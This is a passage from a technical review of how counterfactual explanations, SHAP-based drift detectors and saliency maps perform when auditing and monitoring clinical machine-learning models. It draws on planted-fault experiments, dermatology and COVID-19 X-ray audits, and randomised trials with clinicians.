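| Logistic regression | 94%, 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 81%, 79% | 100% | 3% |
| Small neural network | 99%, 99% | 91% | 19% |
| Boosted trees | 100%, 100% | 0.5% | 0% |

The data shift was the same in every row, so the failure rate depended heavily on the type of model and the search method. The failure rate also had little to do with accuracy. Logistic regression became slightly more accurate, yet almost all its counterfactuals failed. In the student data, whenever a method produced counterfactuals, at least 30% of them failed. In the credit data, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

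Rawal and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper counterfactuals have a higher expected risk of failure. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (robust algorithmic recourse), which prepares for the worst plausible update:

$$x''=\underset{z\in\mathcal A}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\bigl(M_\delta(z),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,z)$$

Δ is a set of small changes to the model's parameters, and *M*<sub>δ</sub> is the model after one of those changes, δ. The penalty ℓ grows as the output moves away from the desired one, and λ is the weight given to distance. The algorithm alternates between finding the parameter change that most increases the penalty for the current counterfactual and adjusting the counterfactual to compensate. If plausible updates could lower patient A's threshold by up to 0.4 mmol/L, a fully robust counterfactual would need a lactate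 below 2.6 mmol/L.

For logistic regression, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, ROAR compared with the gradient search as follows:

| Change in the data | Still valid, gradient search | Still valid, ROAR | Distance, gradient search | Distance, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit records | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans from a different period | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
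| Students at a different school | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |

ROAR tripled the distance on the credit data. On the business loans, it found closer counterfactuals than the gradient search, which doesn't always find the nearest one. Integer programming reduced the distance to 1.50 on the same data, but only 16% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after the update. For neural networks, ROAR works on a linear approximation of the model. After the update, 97% of ROAR's counterfactuals for these networks were valid on both the business loans and the student data, but only 72% were valid on the credit data, where 22% were already invalid before the update.

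Model multiplicity can invalidate a counterfactual without any shift in the data. The first of the two models described earlier gives systolic pressure a weight of 0.5 and diastolic pressure 0.1, and the second reverses these weights. A patient with both pressures one standard deviation above average scores 0.6 in either model. If her alarm clears at 0.3, the nearest counterfactual in the first model lowers systolic pressure alone by 0.6 standard deviations. The second model would score that record 0.54, so the alarm would stay on. Lowering both pressures by 0.5 standard deviations gives a score of exactly 0.3 in both models, at a total distance of 1.0 instead of 0.6. This larger change also produces a more typical patient, since the two pressures usually fall together.

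Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found the same pattern on two credit datasets. They compared methods that minimise distance with one that uses a neural network trained on applicant data to search among realistic records. In almost every comparison, the realistic counterfactuals were valid more often in other models of similar accuracy. However, they required larger changes. The distance-minimising methods sometimes produced absurd advice. For the same applicant, one recommended holding −0.13 real-estate loans and another recommended having two more payments 60–89 days late.

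### Newer tests that include clinical data

By 2026, many robust methods existed, but each team had tested its own method against updates it chose itself. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six robust methods and two standard ones against the same set of updates. Two of their four datasets are clinical. One contains 30 measurements for each of 569 breast tumours, and the other contains eight measurements, used to predict diabetes, for each of 768 people.

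They trained five neural networks on each dataset and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. Some versions started from new random weights or trained on a bootstrap sample. Others had added, deleted or mislabelled training records, different training settings, or a different architecture. The mildest change was a small random adjustment to the finished network's parameters. Here are five of the methods on the clinical data, averaged over all eight kinds of change:

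| Method | Still valid, breast tumours | Distance | Still valid, diabetes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.8% | 1.16 | 58.6% | 0.45 |
| APΔS, which tests random small parameter changes | 58.5% | 0.69 | 83.5% | 0.28 |
| Nearest real case with the desired output | 94.8% | 1.55 | 85.9% | 1.20 |
| BetaRCE, which tests 32 retrained models | 97.0% | 1.86 | 99.3% | 1.13 |
| RobX, which looks for regions of stable predictions | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 1.36 |

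Distance here is the average change per input, in units of that input's typical spread. On the diabetes data, the counterfactuals with near-perfect survival after model updates were three times as far from the original cases as those from the gradient search.

APΔS guarantees its counterfactuals only for small parameter changes, and they can fail after other kinds of update. Its counterfactuals for breast tumours remained valid under 94% of these small changes, but only 11% of retrainings from new random weights. The small changes altered fewer than 1% of the networks' test predictions, while bootstrap retraining altered 4.9%.

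Other recent work continues in both directions. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's worst-case formulation and looks for better solutions to it. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains an ensemble of plausible retrained models and lets the user set the minimum average probability that the ensemble must assign to the desired output. An ensemble probably suits a hospital better, because a hospital is more likely to retrain its model than to adjust the parameters slightly.

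The clinical evidence is limited. Kostrzewa and Zięba simulated every update, and the tumour and diabetes datasets are small and old. They also didn't test how the methods handle inputs that cannot change, such as age, so some of the counterfactuals may be useless as medical advice. The counterfactuals' high survival rates could be different for a hospital model with 126 inputs and several years of changing practice.

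### Why a robust counterfactual makes a poor alarm

A patient who spends six months lowering her blood pressure on a model's advice wants that advice to hold after an update, while an auditor wants to know when an update has changed the model. Research has concentrated on keeping the advice valid. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the aim of robust counterfactuals as guaranteeing that they stay valid after retraining, whether or not the data has shifted.

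An auditor could store a set of counterfactuals at launch and run them through each new version of the model. In the lactate example, the stored record at 2.9 would reveal that the threshold had moved, while the robust one at 2.5 would give the same output as before. Kostrzewa and Zięba's figures show how large this difference can be. Averaged over their four datasets and eight kinds of change, the altered networks reversed these shares of the original outputs:

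| Stored cases | Outputs reversed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test cases | 3.2% |
| Counterfactuals from gradient search | 40% |
| Counterfactuals from RobX | Under 0.1% |

Counterfactuals from the gradient search were about twelve times as sensitive to an update as ordinary cases, because they lie close to the threshold. RobX's counterfactuals were much less sensitive than ordinary cases. A hospital would therefore get a better audit set by picking old records at random than by reusing its patients' robust counterfactuals.

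The same sensitivity causes false alarms. On the breast tumour data, retraining the network from new random weights invalidated half of the gradient search's counterfactuals. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites earlier work in which removing a single training record could also invalidate counterfactuals. An auditor therefore needs to know how many stored counterfactuals fail when the team refits the original model on the original data. If refits typically invalidate 40%, an update that invalidates 45% is unremarkable. The comparison should use the spread of failure rates across refits, because counterfactuals near the same part of the threshold tend to fail together.

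The stored set also has to cover threshold shifts in both directions. If patient A's threshold rises from 3.0 to 3.2, her counterfactual at 2.9 still clears the alarm, so the change goes unnoticed. A second stored record, of a similar patient whose lactate of 3.0 was just enough to trigger the alarm, would no longer do so, which reveals the change. Alternatively, the auditor can repeat the search on the new model and compare the results. In the first example, patient A's nearest counterfactual would move from 2.9 to 2.7, showing both the size and direction of the shift. In the blood pressure example, the new counterfactual would lower diastolic pressure instead of systolic, showing that the model had switched inputs. The more realistic counterfactual, which lowers both pressures, would not reveal the switch.

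Stored counterfactuals can't fail while the model is locked, so replaying them, like replaying any old records, can't detect concept drift or faults in the live data feed. If they fail after an update, the model now classifies some patients near the threshold differently. As with the bail records, the new classifications may be more accurate.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

A counterfactual for an image has to change something a doctor can recognise, because a single pixel is not a meaningful input in the way that lactate or blood pressure is. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images and dermatologists' descriptions of them to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They posted the work in 2023 as a preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering*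 later published it as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model, trained on the original data. ModelDerm 2018 was an academic model whose later version gained approval for use in Europe. The fifth was a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition, with three networks instead of 90.

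DeGrave and colleagues used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. For each classifier and each type of image, they trained a separate generator, a neural network that redraws a picture to obtain a chosen output from the classifier. Training rewarded the generator for three things:

- the classifier gave the new picture the chosen output;
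- a second network could not tell the new picture from a real one;
- the generator could turn the new picture back into something close to the original.

These correspond roughly to the threshold, the permitted changes and the distance in the optimisation problem. DeGrave and colleagues used their judgement to set the weight on the third requirement, lowering it from the recommended 100 to 3 so that people could see the differences.

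For every original image, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two board-certified dermatologists first rejected images with visible artefacts. An original stayed in the audit only if its counterfactuals passed this check for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs. The dermatologists then judged each pair independently, without knowing which classifier it came from or which image was meant to look malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they could see. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set of 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

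Some of the differences they reported most often were legitimate signs of melanoma, but others were not:

| Difference between the pictures | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | No established link |
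| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin in photographs | More malignant | No established link |

Darker surrounding skin was most prominent for the competition classifier, which had been trained only on images of light skin. The generated pictures can't show whether the cause was skin tone, shadow or camera settings. Any of these could lead to worse results for patients with dark skin.

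In *More than skin deep* (2024), a university account of the study from the Allen School, co-leader Su-In Lee says that saliency maps would probably miss such findings. A map can highlight a lesion but cannot show whether the classifier responded to its darkness, texture or number of colours, because all three occupy the same pixels.

### Artefacts from the image generator

The dermatologists described what the generator had changed, which isn't necessarily what the classifier had responded to. In the earlier version, the second network compared each new picture with real images that had received the same output from the classifier. This could lead the generator to copy features that merely accompanied that output. If most images that a classifier calls malignant contain a ruler, for example, the generator might add one even though the classifier ignores rulers. DeGrave and colleagues changed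 the comparison to real images regardless of the classifier's output, to make irrelevant changes less likely. Comparing two generated pictures with each other, rather than one of them with the original, also cancels any distortion that affects both.

They tested one finding directly by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a standard formula instead of a generator. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is good evidence for the pinkness result. Most of the other features, such as the pattern of pigment, could not be changed one at a time as reliably, so those findings depend more on the generator.

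*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish counterfactual retinal images, made with a newer type of generator, from real ones. But a convincing picture can still contain a change that the classifier ignores. Screening can also bias the audit. If the generator draws a feature badly, the dermatologists will reject many of the pictures that contain it, and the audit may underestimate how much the classifier relies on that feature.

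The frequency of a difference isn't a direct measure of its influence either, because it also depends on how many images have the feature, which changes the generator produces easily, and what the dermatologists notice. A subtle change in texture could change the output substantially without either dermatologist noticing.

### Repeating a counterfactual audit

No published study appears to have repeated a counterfactual audit on one clinical model over time. DeGrave and colleagues audited each classifier once. Features such as pinkness affected predictions differently across the smartphone apps and academic models they compared, so the method can distinguish models with different training data and designs. It is unclear whether it could distinguish successive versions of one model, which would probably be much more alike.

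A repeat audit would need a new generator for each new version of the classifier. A change in the results could then come from the classifier, the generator, the choice of images or the dermatologists. DeGrave and colleagues checked the effect of the generator by retraining generators for the same classifier, and found that the same features varied between the benign and malignant pictures. This suggests that the set of features is stable, but auditors tracking a classifier over time would also need to know how much the frequency of each feature varies from one generator to another. Measuring that would be slow, because training one generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor.

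Chance alone could produce fairly large differences between audits. For the competition classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the 100 dermoscopic pairs, with a standard error of about 5 points. A second audit of the unchanged classifier on 100 new images could differ from the first by up to about 14 points. Reusing the same images would reduce this error. Mixing old and new pairs in one blinded session would keep a change in the dermatologists' habits from being mistaken for a change in the model.

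Much of the material needed to repeat the audit is available. *Dermatology AI audit* (2023) contains the trained generators and the competition classifier. Updated models are harder to obtain. ModelDerm's developers declined to share the parameters of their latest version because they planned to commercialise it, so the audit covers the 2018 model rather than the version approved for patients in Europe.

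## Tests with planted faults and simulated shifts

When a repeat audit of a real model gives a different result, auditors may not know whether the model, the patients or the explanation method caused the difference. Researchers can remove that doubt by altering the data or damaging a model in a known way. They then count how often a monitor detects the change and how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

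### A classifier that compares old and new explanations

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed a monitor for tabular data called the explanation shift detector. It works in five steps:

1. Train the prediction model and leave it unchanged.
2. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the same population as the training data, and label them "old".
3. Compute SHAP values for cases that arrive later, and label them "new". This step needs no outcomes.
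4. Train a second classifier, the detector, on half of these explanations to tell old from new.
5. Measure the detector's AUROC on the other half.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the detector cannot tell the two sets apart. A higher value means the explanations have changed. The detector is usually a logistic regression, so its weights indicate which inputs' SHAP values changed.

In the hypothetical lactate model, suppose average lactate rises by 0.3 mmol/L while its standard deviation stays at 1.5. Lactate's SHAP values then rise by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on average, which is a fifth of their standard deviation. If the SHAP values are normally distributed, the detector's AUROC is only about 0.56, because most new explanations look like old ones. The same shift raises the average patient's predicted odds of deterioration by about 16%.

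A logistic regression mostly detects changes in averages. If lactate became more variable without a change in its mean, the SHAP values would spread out in both directions and the AUROC would stay close to 0.5. A more flexible detector, such as boosted trees, could detect the wider spread.

### Three synthetic tests

Mougan and colleagues planted three changes in artificial data, with 50,000 cases before and after each one. They compared distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

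The hardest change to see was an increase in the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2, with the distribution of each input unchanged. The outcome was the product of the two inputs plus a little noise, and the model was a set of boosted trees. Testing each input separately gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so a chart of either input would have looked normal. The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

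They also shifted an input that had no bearing on the outcome, to see which monitors would raise a false alarm. Finally, they swapped the ranges of two inputs whose sum determined the outcome, so that the changes cancelled out in the predictions. These were the results:

| Planted change | Inputs tested one at a time | Predictions | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation rises from 0 to 0.2 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
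| Unused input shifts | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two inputs swap ranges | Detectable, since the ranges do not overlap | Missed | Detected |

SHAP is the only monitor with the desired result in every row. But a team that charts its inputs and predictions would also detect both changes that affect the model, and it could avoid the false alarm by leaving out inputs the model doesn't use.

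The correlation result also depends on the model. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that average zero, as in the earlier lactate and age example, SHAP assigns half of the prediction to each input, so the SHAP values add no information to the predictions. In a linear model with fixed background data, each input's SHAP value depends only on that input, so a change in the correlation between two inputs would not alter the distribution of either input's SHAP values.

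### Very small p-values and clinical importance

A p-value of 10⁻¹⁵³ looks like overwhelming evidence of a serious problem, but most of its size comes from the number of cases. For two groups of *n* cases each, the one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is approximately

$$p\approx e^{-nD^2}$$

where *D* is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The reported p-value implies a gap of about 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. With 500 cases in each group, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.03. With 200, it would give 0.25, and a monitor with the usual threshold of 0.05 would stay silent.

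The rise of 0.3 mmol/L in average lactate would produce a gap of about the same size. With 50,000 patients in each period, an average rise of 0.03 mmol/L would typically give a p-value of about 0.05. Laboratories often report lactate to one decimal place, so the test would detect a change too small to appear in any one patient's result.

A hospital with a large database will find a "significant" change in its SHAP values nearly every quarter. The p-value measures how confident the team can be that some change occurred. To decide whether to respond, the team has to choose in advance how large a change matters, such as one that would alter the number of alerts on a ward, and then estimate the size of the actual change and its uncertainty.

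*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports a planted test more usefully, giving the detection rate, delay and number of false positives for four sizes of shift, averaged over five runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector caught 30% of the smallest shifts, after an average of 7.4 days, and 90% of the largest, after 2.0 days, with an average of 0.2 false positives. A method listed as "adversarial", which usually means a classifier trained to tell old data from new, had no false positives but missed all the smallest shifts and over half of the largest. The population stability index caught 40% of the smallest shifts but averaged 1.6 false positives. The comparison includes no SHAP monitor, and hospitals would need the same figures for one to set a sensible alarm threshold.

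### Census data and simpler monitors

Mougan and colleagues also tried the detector on US census records. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then compared its explanations for that data with its explanations for each state's 2018 data. California differed least from the original data and Puerto Rico differed most, with citizenship status contributing most to Puerto Rico's difference.

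Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), gives a different result for what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that Kansas differed most on the commuting task and that place of birth was among the main reasons. Both accounts describe the same training state, years, and types of model and detector, so it's hard to know how repeatable the result is. The detector's AUROC also doesn't show whether the commuting predictions were worse in Kansas or Puerto Rico than in California.

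The thesis has a more informative comparison with simpler monitors. In one experiment, Mougan Navarro gradually increased the correlation between two inputs. In another, he left an ethnic group out of the training data for an income model and gradually increased that group's share of the new data. For each monitor, he calculated the correlation between its output and the size of the planted change, so a perfect monitor would score 1:

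| Monitor | Rising input correlation | Unseen group, logistic regression | Unseen group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Each input tested separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Comparison of SHAP rankings | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The explanation shift detector did well throughout, but simply comparing the predictions worked almost as well. The scores come from income records and artificial data, and they measure how steadily a monitor responds as the change grows, not how often it raises a false alarm.

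The bottom row is the most relevant to the hospital whose top input changed from lactate to age. Comparing rankings was the least reliable monitor in both unseen-group columns, because a ranking stays the same until SHAP values change enough for two inputs to trade places.

The detector's AUROC for a given shift depends on the types of prediction model and detector used. For one planted shift, Mougan Navarro combined seven types of prediction model with several types of detector and got AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.63. A hospital therefore could not reuse an alarm threshold set for another hospital's model. To set its own, it would have to run the detector many times on pairs of samples from a stable period and see how high the AUROC goes by chance.

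The same pattern appears in simulated port surveillance, where *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models* planted six changes and repeated each test 30 times. Monitors based on attributions and on the model's output probabilities each detected all six changes. A test on the input data had an average p-value above 0.05 for four of them. On unchanged data, the attribution monitor's p-values averaged 0.55. A well-calibrated test should average 0.5 when nothing has changed, so this figure is no cause for concern, although the paper describes it as a possible sign of oversensitivity.

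If monitoring output probabilities detects most of the problems that monitoring attributions does, the main argument for monitoring SHAP is that it can help locate the problem. For example, if an alarm is linked to the lactate input, the data team can start there.

Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect concept drift and therefore cannot predict a loss of accuracy. This agrees with the earlier proof that concept drift leaves a locked model's attributions unchanged. In a 2022 workshop paper, also titled *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues had been more optimistic, concluding that a change in explanations could be a better sign of declining performance than a change in inputs or predictions.

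In one test in the workshop paper, SHAP does reveal a changed relation between inputs and outcome. The outcome was first one input squared times the other, and then the inputs swapped roles. The distributions of the inputs, outcomes and predictions stayed the same, while the SHAP values changed. But the SHAP values came from two models, one fitted to each version of the outcome. A hospital with enough new outcomes to fit a second model could simply check the accuracy of the first. The second model's SHAP values might then help explain a loss of accuracy, if the team allowed for the changes in SHAP values that retraining alone can cause.

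### Tracing a change in the average prediction

In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) start from the predictions instead. If the average predicted risk on a ward has gone up, their method shows which patients account for the increase by dividing it among subgroups defined by the branches of a decision tree. It applies Shapley's rule to changes in the size of each subgroup rather than to a single patient's inputs.

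Take a small tree that predicts a 5% risk of deterioration for patients with normal lactate. For patients with high lactate, it predicts 40% if they are over 65 and 20% if they are younger. Between two quarters, the ward's patients change as follows:

| | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high lactate | 20% | 40% |
| Of those, patients over 65 | 50% | 75% |
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 17% |

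Changing only the share of patients with high lactate raises the average risk to 15%, and then changing the ages adds the last 2 points. In the opposite order, the ages add 1 point and lactate adds 6. Averaging the two orders attributes 5.5 points to the larger share of patients with high lactate and 1.5 points to the change in patients' ages.

A single tree completely explains its own average prediction. For a model made of many trees, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree, measure how much of the overall change it leaves unexplained, and keep the one that leaves the least. They tried this with 100 trees on breast cancer data, comparing cases reported in January 1989 with later ones. The average predicted probability of malignancy was about 25 percentage points lower in the later cases. The worst tree left 31% of this change unexplained and the best left 0.4%. The best tree attributed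 most of the change to one subgroup, cases with low scores for normal nucleoli (a feature of the cell nucleus), which were more common in the later data. The calculation took about a second.

A subgroup is more practical than a changed SHAP ranking, because staff can look up its patients and check whether their records are correct. But if two changes cancel out, the average prediction stays the same and the method has nothing to explain. Even when the unexplained share is small, the subgroup may not be the real cause, and another tree with nearly as good a score might single out different patients. Nobody planted the breast cancer shift, so there is no correct answer to compare with the result. The method also can't show whether the lower predictions were right.

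### Planted drift and loss of accuracy

A monitor is most useful if it raises alerts when accuracy falls but not during harmless changes. In some experiments in *FMMO* (2026), planted drift left the top five inputs and their average SHAP values unchanged. A detector that examined all the inputs together raised an alert, while the model's estimated AUROC stayed within its normal range. In another experiment, the SHAP ranking changed, and both the detector and the accuracy estimate raised alerts.

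*FMMO* treats the stable SHAP values as a limitation. A hospital might see them as correct, since the drift did not appear to harm the model. That interpretation depends on an accuracy estimate calculated from the model's own confidence, not from true outcomes. The estimate would also miss concept drift.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the causal relations among survey answers, including a family history of illness and how much a condition interferes with work. Altering one of those relations reduced the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the standard input monitors raised a reliable alarm, including separate tests on the three inputs with the highest SHAP rankings. Choosing which inputs to watch by their SHAP importance therefore did not help.

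The closest planted test on clinical data is probably *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*. It used glucose readings from a trial of adults with type 1 diabetes and simulated changes in patient behaviour and sensor noise for a model that predicts dangerously low blood sugar. The study recommends tracking the inputs, the model's performance and the SHAP importance of each input together, which can help to tell a faulty sensor from a change in behaviour. Because this combination includes performance measures that need outcomes, its success would not show that SHAP alone could tell the two apart.

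### The claim that explanations change first

A monitor that warned of a fall in accuracy before it happened would be very valuable to a hospital. In *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI*, Hemachandran and Vijay Anand (2026) claim that TEAL-XAI does this. TEAL-XAI repeatedly retrains boosted trees and uses SHAP to select their inputs. They report that SHAP importance changed in the third of ten time windows, and that accuracy began to fall only in the fifth, when they injected drift.

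The data were records of computer network traffic from 1999, and the task was to detect attacks. For the sudden drift, they added noise and flipped some of the labels. Their own accuracy figures do not fit the claim:

| Model | Window 1 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5, drift injected | Window 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAL-XAI | 99.73% | 99.61% | 99.55% | 99.47% | 99.12% |
| Random forest | 99.22% | 98.54% | 97.81% | 96.73% | 93.18% |
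| Neural network | 99.38% | 98.72% | 97.93% | 96.84% | 92.97% |

Accuracy fell in every window. By the third, when the supposed SHAP warning appeared, the random forest's accuracy had already fallen 0.68 percentage points. Drift that began in the fifth window also can't have caused a change in the third. That change could be ordinary variation, or the data could already have been changing for some other reason. The study has a separate scenario in which gradual drift begins in the third window, which may be a source of confusion.

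The evidence for the SHAP change itself is weak. Hemachandran and Vijay Anand report the same three leading inputs in windows one to four. The changes they quantify, a 47% rise in one input's importance and a 23% fall in another's, came after the injection. They don't give a threshold for calling the earlier change detectable or show how much SHAP importance varies between windows without drift.

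They also trained a new model for each window, so some of the change in SHAP importance could come from retraining. Training each model requires labelled data, and a hospital with labels can measure accuracy directly. The result is therefore no reason to expect two periods' notice from SHAP values when a hospital's model is locked and outcomes have not yet arrived.

*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) provides better evidence that explanations can change before accuracy falls. It kept its model frozen and recorded the expected outcome of six drift scenarios before running them. The model classified graphs, which are networks of connected points, and could use either of two signals, a favoured one and a backup. The explanation shifted to the backup one or two steps after the favoured signal stopped being useful, while accuracy held. Accuracy fell only once the backup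 was lost too, a median of 33 steps after the loss of the favoured signal.

One control scenario checked that there was no such lead when the model had no backup, and another checked for false alarms when nothing had changed. The study also identifies a blind spot for harm that comes through something the explanation does not track, such as background density in the graphs.

A hospital model could behave similarly if it used the laboratory lactate whenever the bedside analyser result was missing. If the analyser's results gradually stopped arriving, SHAP credit would move to the laboratory result while the model's scores stayed accurate. The team could tell from the change in SHAP values that the model now depended on a single feed. They could also tell this from a count of missing analyser results, which would be easier to understand.

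Hospitals can run this kind of test on their own records. For example, a team could take a year of stored data, remove every troponin result after a chosen date, and see which of its monitors raises an alarm first. This would imitate the new laboratory code that cut off troponin results from the Mayo Clinic's model. Repeating the test on months without a planted fault would show how many false alarms each monitor produces. A fair comparison would set the monitors to the same false alarm rate, because any monitor can detect a fault early if it raises enough alarms.

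### Faults planted inside image models

For image models, researchers can plant a fault in the network itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of its reasoning should change. Maps from plain gradients did, but maps from guided backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass back through the network, stayed much the same when the later layers were random. These maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any model.

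An auditor who used such a method could compare maps from before and after a disastrous update and see almost no difference. The randomisation test takes little computation and can rule a method out before an audit begins. Passing it proves little, since a map can change when the whole network is randomised and still fail to reveal a subtle fault.

The faults that worry clinicians are usually more subtle, such as a network relying on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted signals like this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their images included X-rays of hands and knees. They trained some models on images where a tag, a stripe or a blur accompanied a particular label and others on ordinary images, then examined both sets with several kinds of explanation.

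The explanations were ineffective when the reviewer did not know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was a blur. Feature attributions also produced false alarms by highlighting signals the model didn't rely on. A reviewer could therefore reject a sound model as well as approve a faulty one.

A reviewer usually has to suspect a fault already to find it with saliency maps. A map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one. If 1% of X-rays carry the tag, a reviewer who examines 20 random maps has an 18% chance of seeing any tagged image, and one who examines 100 has a 63% chance. The reviewer then has to recognise that the highlighted tag matters. A blur covers the whole image, so no highlighted region would reveal it.

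Once someone suspects the tag, the team can test it more directly by adding it to some images, removing it from others and checking whether the model's output changes. A saliency map is most useful just before this step, when it can help the team choose which feature to test.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Attribution did help expose a real fault early in the pandemic. Many teams had reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reproduced such a model and found that it performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

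The training data had made the fault likely because positive and negative images often came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source. Saliency maps showed that the networks often relied on areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also generated counterfactual images, an approach they later developed further in the dermatology audit. They then edited the X-rays directly, for instance by swapping the side markers between positive and negative images, and the networks' outputs changed.

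This shows that attributions can find spurious signals, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had reason to suspect the data before they looked at any maps. The markers were visible, confined to a small area and present in many images, unlike the blur that the explanations failed to reveal in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Moving the markers provided stronger evidence than the maps alone.

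DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at another hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, a network that relies on a type of portable X-ray machine could stay accurate wherever doctors use that machine for the sickest patients. Explanations can lead an auditor to suspect such a shortcut even when accuracy stays high. However, the audit compared models at one time, so it doesn't show whether saliency maps would reveal a shortcut that appears after an update.

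Auditors also can't assume that the explanations reflect what a model relies on, because a developer can build a model that uses unacceptable features but produces acceptable explanations.

### Trials with clinicians and other reviewers

An explanation that exposes a fault is useful only if the person looking at it notices the fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA*, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked them to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

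Some of the cases came with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with heat maps on the X-rays. Without any AI help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

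| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

With a biased model, the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and the confidence interval for this gain included zero. The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not act on this clue. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way. Training might help, but the study did not test that.

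Newer trials are no more reassuring. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some explanations highlighted part of the X-ray, and others showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with highlighted regions and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Highlighting made physicians quicker to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

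Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that clinicians were more confident but no more accurate when they saw explanations with the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. Increased confidence is a poor measure of whether explanations help an audit, because a faulty model's explanations should make reviewers less confident.

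These trials tested doctors who were diagnosing one patient at a time. An auditor is not treating patients, has more time, and can compare hundreds of explanations with those produced at the model's launch. Researchers could test auditing directly by giving auditors pairs of model versions, some with a planted fault, and counting how many faults they find with and without explanations.

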